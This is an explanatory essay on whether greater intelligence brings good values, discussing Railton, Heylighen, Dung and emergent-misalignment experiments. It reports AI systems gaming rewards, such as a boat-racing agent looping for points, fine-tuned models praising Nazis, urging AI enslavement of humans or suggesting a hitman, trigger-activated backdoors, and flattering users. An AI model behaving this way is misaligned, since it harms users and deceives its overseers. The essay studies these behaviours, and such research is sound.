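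This is plausible about communities, but a machine might get the benefits of cooperation without any concern for others. A thousand copies of a paperclip maximizer would share their data because they would all want the same thing. They would also cooperate with people as long as that produced the most paperclips. Railton hopes that superintelligent machines would see that humans are worth more as partners than "as peons or fodder". Suppose human workers make 1,000 paperclips a day for the maximizer, and supporting them takes the equivalent of 400, leaving a gain of 600. If robots could make 900 with the same land and energy, and took the equivalent of only 100 to support, the gain would rise to 800 and the maximizer would get rid of the workers. An agent that gave weight to the workers' own goals would have a reason to keep them.

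In the 2022 Annual Uehiro Lectures in Practical Ethics, Railton asked whether the learning methods that had enabled machines to master games and translation could also teach them to identify moral issues. Language models have since made progress on this. Francis Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* cites studies in which models that reason better also seem to be better at moral reasoning. If so, the ability to detect what matters ethically seems to develop along with general ability. That would not settle whether the motivation to act on it develops too.

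### Training by reward

Dung thinks the way engineers currently build AI gives some reason to expect goals and abilities to be independent. In reinforcement learning, a program tries various actions and receives a numerical reward that depends on the results. A training algorithm then adjusts the program to make the actions that led to more reward more likely. Engineers choose the reward function, which is the rule that determines the reward. Dung observes that a program can become very good at collecting reward under almost any reward function.

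A program can become skilled at following a rule that fails to capture what the engineers wanted. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players on average without ever finishing the race, so learning to score well did not teach it the goal the engineers intended.

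One limit Dung mentions is that the reward can't be too rare. If a program began by typing at random and was rewarded only for writing a great novel, it would never get a reward, so it would never improve. But this limit doesn't favour good goals over bad ones. A program could get frequent rewards for cheating customers and very rare ones for making peace between two countries.

The argument assumes that the reward function determines what a program wants, at least in Dung's deflationary sense of having a goal. This is doubtful in some cases, because a program can learn to pursue something that merely correlated with reward during training. If every target in the game had been red, the program might have learned to chase red things. But such a mismatch would hardly help Railton, since it would be another way a skilled program could end up with a strange goal.

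Dung himself raises a more important caveat, that it is an open question whether many different reward functions could teach a program to solve as wide a range of real-world problems as a superintelligence could. If only a few could, the need for broad ability would limit the rewards engineers could use, and indirectly the goals of the resulting systems. He also notes that the argument may not apply to systems trained in other ways, partly because it is harder to say what their final goals would be.

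The caveat applies to language models, which get much of their broad ability from learning to predict human writing. Nobody has produced a system with comparable knowledge of law, medicine and poetry by rewarding it only for making paperclips. Learning from people may therefore be the practical way to get broad ability, and people's writing is full of their values. But engineers can keep training a model after it has acquired this ability, and the later training can change its values.

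### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a language model to do one bad thing could make it behave badly in many unrelated ways. They called this emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, some new ones and other groups' work.

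The researchers gave GPT-4o further training (fine-tuning) on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks. The researchers also asked it eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values, and the researchers counted scores below 30 as misaligned. They left out answers too incoherent to judge.

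The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. These answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology, and a suggestion that a woman fed up with her husband might hire a hitman. With the more capable GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

Betley and colleagues compared these models with three others.

| Fine-tuning | Broad misalignment |
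|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no warning to the user | Yes |
| Secure code | No similar effect |
| Insecure code that the user had asked for, for example to teach a class | No similar effect |
| Answers that comply with harmful requests | No similar effect |

The most informative comparison is with the models that learned to write the same insecure code on request, which didn't become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intention behind the code matters more than the code itself. A teacher may have a good reason to ask for an example of insecure code, whereas an assistant that secretly gives it to a beginner seems to mean harm.

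The researchers found a similar effect with lists of numbers. They told a model to be "evil and misaligned" and collected nearly 15,000 number sequences that it produced. The sequences often included numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911. Models fine-tuned on the sequences, without the instruction, also became misaligned, most clearly when asked questions in the same format as the training examples.

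Other groups have produced the effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, with misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. The effect varies from question to question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on particular questions before fine-tuning to partly predict how misaligned its answers to them would be afterwards.

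### Links among values

These experiments suggest that a language model's values are linked, because training a model to write insecure code also changed its opinion of Nazis. Several groups have found patterns of activity inside the models that seem to explain the link. One group identified a "toxic persona" pattern that becomes stronger with training on insecure code and then appears when the model answers ordinary questions. Others reduced the misalignment by suppressing similar patterns.

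The link may come from human writing. In novels, news reports and court records, people who secretly sabotage a beginner's work often have other vices too, so the easiest way for a model to learn the sabotage may be to learn the whole character. Linked values could also make some goals less likely than others, since training that gave a model one odd goal might also give it several related ones.

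But the link is only a tendency, and further training can weaken it. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) mentions a study in which Soligo and colleagues avoided the broad misalignment by fine-tuning with a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure de Blanc used to compare an agent's old and new models. Other researchers reversed much of the misalignment by training on fairly few harmless examples, even when these were all about one unrelated subject.

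The link can make a model worse as easily as better. If a model's good qualities tend to go together, its bad ones may too. A small mistake in training could therefore make the model bad in many ways, whereas if its values were separate, the harm would be limited to one.

### Whether values are linked to accuracy

Railton's hypothesis depends on a different link, between having good values and getting things right. A model's values could be strongly linked to one another, and the model could still reason equally well with a good set of values or a bad one.

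The experiments provide only indirect evidence about this. The misaligned answers were coherent because the researchers excluded those that weren't. The effect was stronger in more capable models. In the supplement to their article, Betley and colleagues report more misalignment in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o, and almost none in the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They think the best current explanation is that models infer a malicious intention behind the training examples and generalize it to other situations, which takes fairly advanced reasoning. If so, these models became misaligned partly because they were capable enough to infer what sort of assistant would have written the code.

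The models trained on insecure code did worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common human falsehoods. This result does not clearly support Railton, because the same models were also more willing to deceive. They may have given false answers because they did not know the true ones, or despite knowing them. Bad medical advice, for example, can require good medical knowledge, since a poisoner needs to know the safe dose of a drug in order to exceed it.

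Betley and colleagues also produced models that misbehaved only when a user's message contained a trigger, such as a particular word. A trigger word doesn't erase what a model knows, so each model could presumably draw on much the same knowledge with or without it. This counts against the idea that bad behaviour has to come from a damaged understanding of the world, although the experiment didn't measure how well the models reasoned in each case.

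One follow-up comes closer to connecting errors with values. The researchers fine-tuned models on incorrect answers that people had written, and the models became broadly misaligned. In this case the misaligned models also tended to be incoherent, so it is unclear whether learning the errors damaged their values or the training damaged their thinking in general.

One could test Railton's hypothesis by training two copies of a model on equal amounts of data, one to pursue cruel ends and the other kind ones, and comparing their results on difficult problems. A cruel model might give wrong answers on purpose, so each copy would need a reason to do its best. The cruel copy could be told that a correct answer would help it harm somebody. If it still did consistently worse than the kind copy on problems in physics and planning, that would be good evidence that good judgement and good goals have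 a common source. If the two did equally well, Railton could still say that a model that was cruel from the start would learn less well, because both copies would have acquired their general abilities before their different values. Testing this would require training models with different values from the beginning.

### Values from evolution

Heylighen thinks intelligence could not have evolved without values. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, he explains that an animal's preferences rule out some harmful behaviour before natural selection does. An animal that dislikes bitter tastes, for example, spits out a poisonous berry instead of dying from it. Over time evolution added pain, fear, attachment and many other mechanisms, and humans have added concepts and social norms. A bat uses echolocation both to locate things and to distinguish which to chase and which to avoid.

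Heylighen argues that any intelligence in the real world needs values to judge what is relevant. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has about 30⁶⁰, or 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences of moves, and there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ ways to write 500 words with a vocabulary of 10,000. No computer could evaluate all of these against a utility function. He concludes that an agent needs many values to pick out the few options worth considering, and that a machine that cared only about paperclips would be too inflexible to take over the world.

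Chess is a poor example for this conclusion. AlphaZero doesn't examine all 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences either. It learned which positions and moves looked promising by playing against itself, with only wins, draws and losses as feedback. Its many learned preferences all serve one aim. A paperclip maximizer could similarly learn to notice steel prices and ignore birdsong. The number of possibilities shows that an intelligent agent needs many instrumental preferences, but not that it needs more than one final goal.

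Heylighen would point out that the real world has no fixed rules or limited set of pieces. A machine that tried to list everything that might get in its way would never finish, because it would have to consider termites, software bugs, meteorites and so on. But an agent can pursue one overriding goal without making such a list. A mother on a sinking ship may care only about saving her child, and she can look for a lifeboat without first considering everything that might go wrong.

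Even if evolved intelligence always involves values, those values needn't be good. Heylighen says that natural selection promotes selfishness, and he traces wars and struggles for power to the same evolutionary source. He also thinks AI has no inherent values, because it didn't arise from anything like a struggle to stay alive. Language models have only "acquired preferences", which they get from human texts and from training on users' reactions. His account of evolution therefore describes how organisms came to have values, but doesn't show that an intelligent machine must have any particular ones.

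He expects the acquired preferences to be mostly decent, since people usually write things that their readers will find acceptable. He says there is zero probability that a language model asked to design a system for making as many paperclips as possible would propose using human flesh. The experiments on insecure code make this look overconfident. GPT-4o had learned from a vast amount of human writing, yet training it on 6,000 examples of insecure code was enough to make it recommend murder. Human writing contains villains as well as respectable people, and further training can make a model more like either.

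### Selection for intelligence

The April 2026 essay against strong orthogonality predicts that competition will eventually lead the most successful machines to want intelligence for its own sake. It draws on the philosopher Nick Land, who thought that aims such as self-preservation and gaining resources start as means but soon become ends, because the agents that pursue them most directly tend to win. On this view, the same happens with intelligence because it improves every other means.

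A machine that wants paperclips can also pursue intelligence as a means to making them. The argument is that its goal would slow it down, because it would have to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its picture of the world changed, and to protect the goal from accidental change. Suppose this work takes 1% of its resources each year, and a rival that wants only intelligence doesn't have to do it. If both start at the same size and the rival doubles every year, the paperclip maximizer grows by a factor of 1.98 a year. After 10 years it will be about 90% of its rival's size, and after 70 years about half.

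The prediction therefore depends on how long the competition lasts and how close it is. A 1% disadvantage could be decisive after centuries of competition between otherwise equal machines, but would hardly matter if one machine had a year's lead and used it to disable the others. A machine that wanted intelligence also may not avoid such disadvantages, since it would have to decide what counts as intelligence and protect that goal too.

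Competition may not favour machines that want intelligence for its own sake. Such a machine might spend its resources on pure mathematics while a less intelligent rival built weapons. Selection favours whatever survives and spreads, and intelligence helps with that only when its benefits outweigh the resources it uses. Bacteria, for example, have been very successful without it. At most, we could expect competition to produce machines that act as if they wanted to survive, which they could do for the sake of almost any long-term goal.

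Defenders of orthogonality reply that even the strong form of their thesis is about which minds a designer who understood intelligence well enough could build, not which goals competition produces. They accept that evolution or training is more likely to produce some goals than others. This seems to be the right reading of the thesis, but it means that anyone who predicts that real machines will have arbitrary goals needs evidence about how people will build and select those machines.

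Developers and customers currently do most of the selecting. Heylighen points out that they favour systems that users find helpful, and that as one result, systems tend to flatter users. A machine could be selected for telling people what they wanted to hear, whether or not it cared about intelligence or about them.
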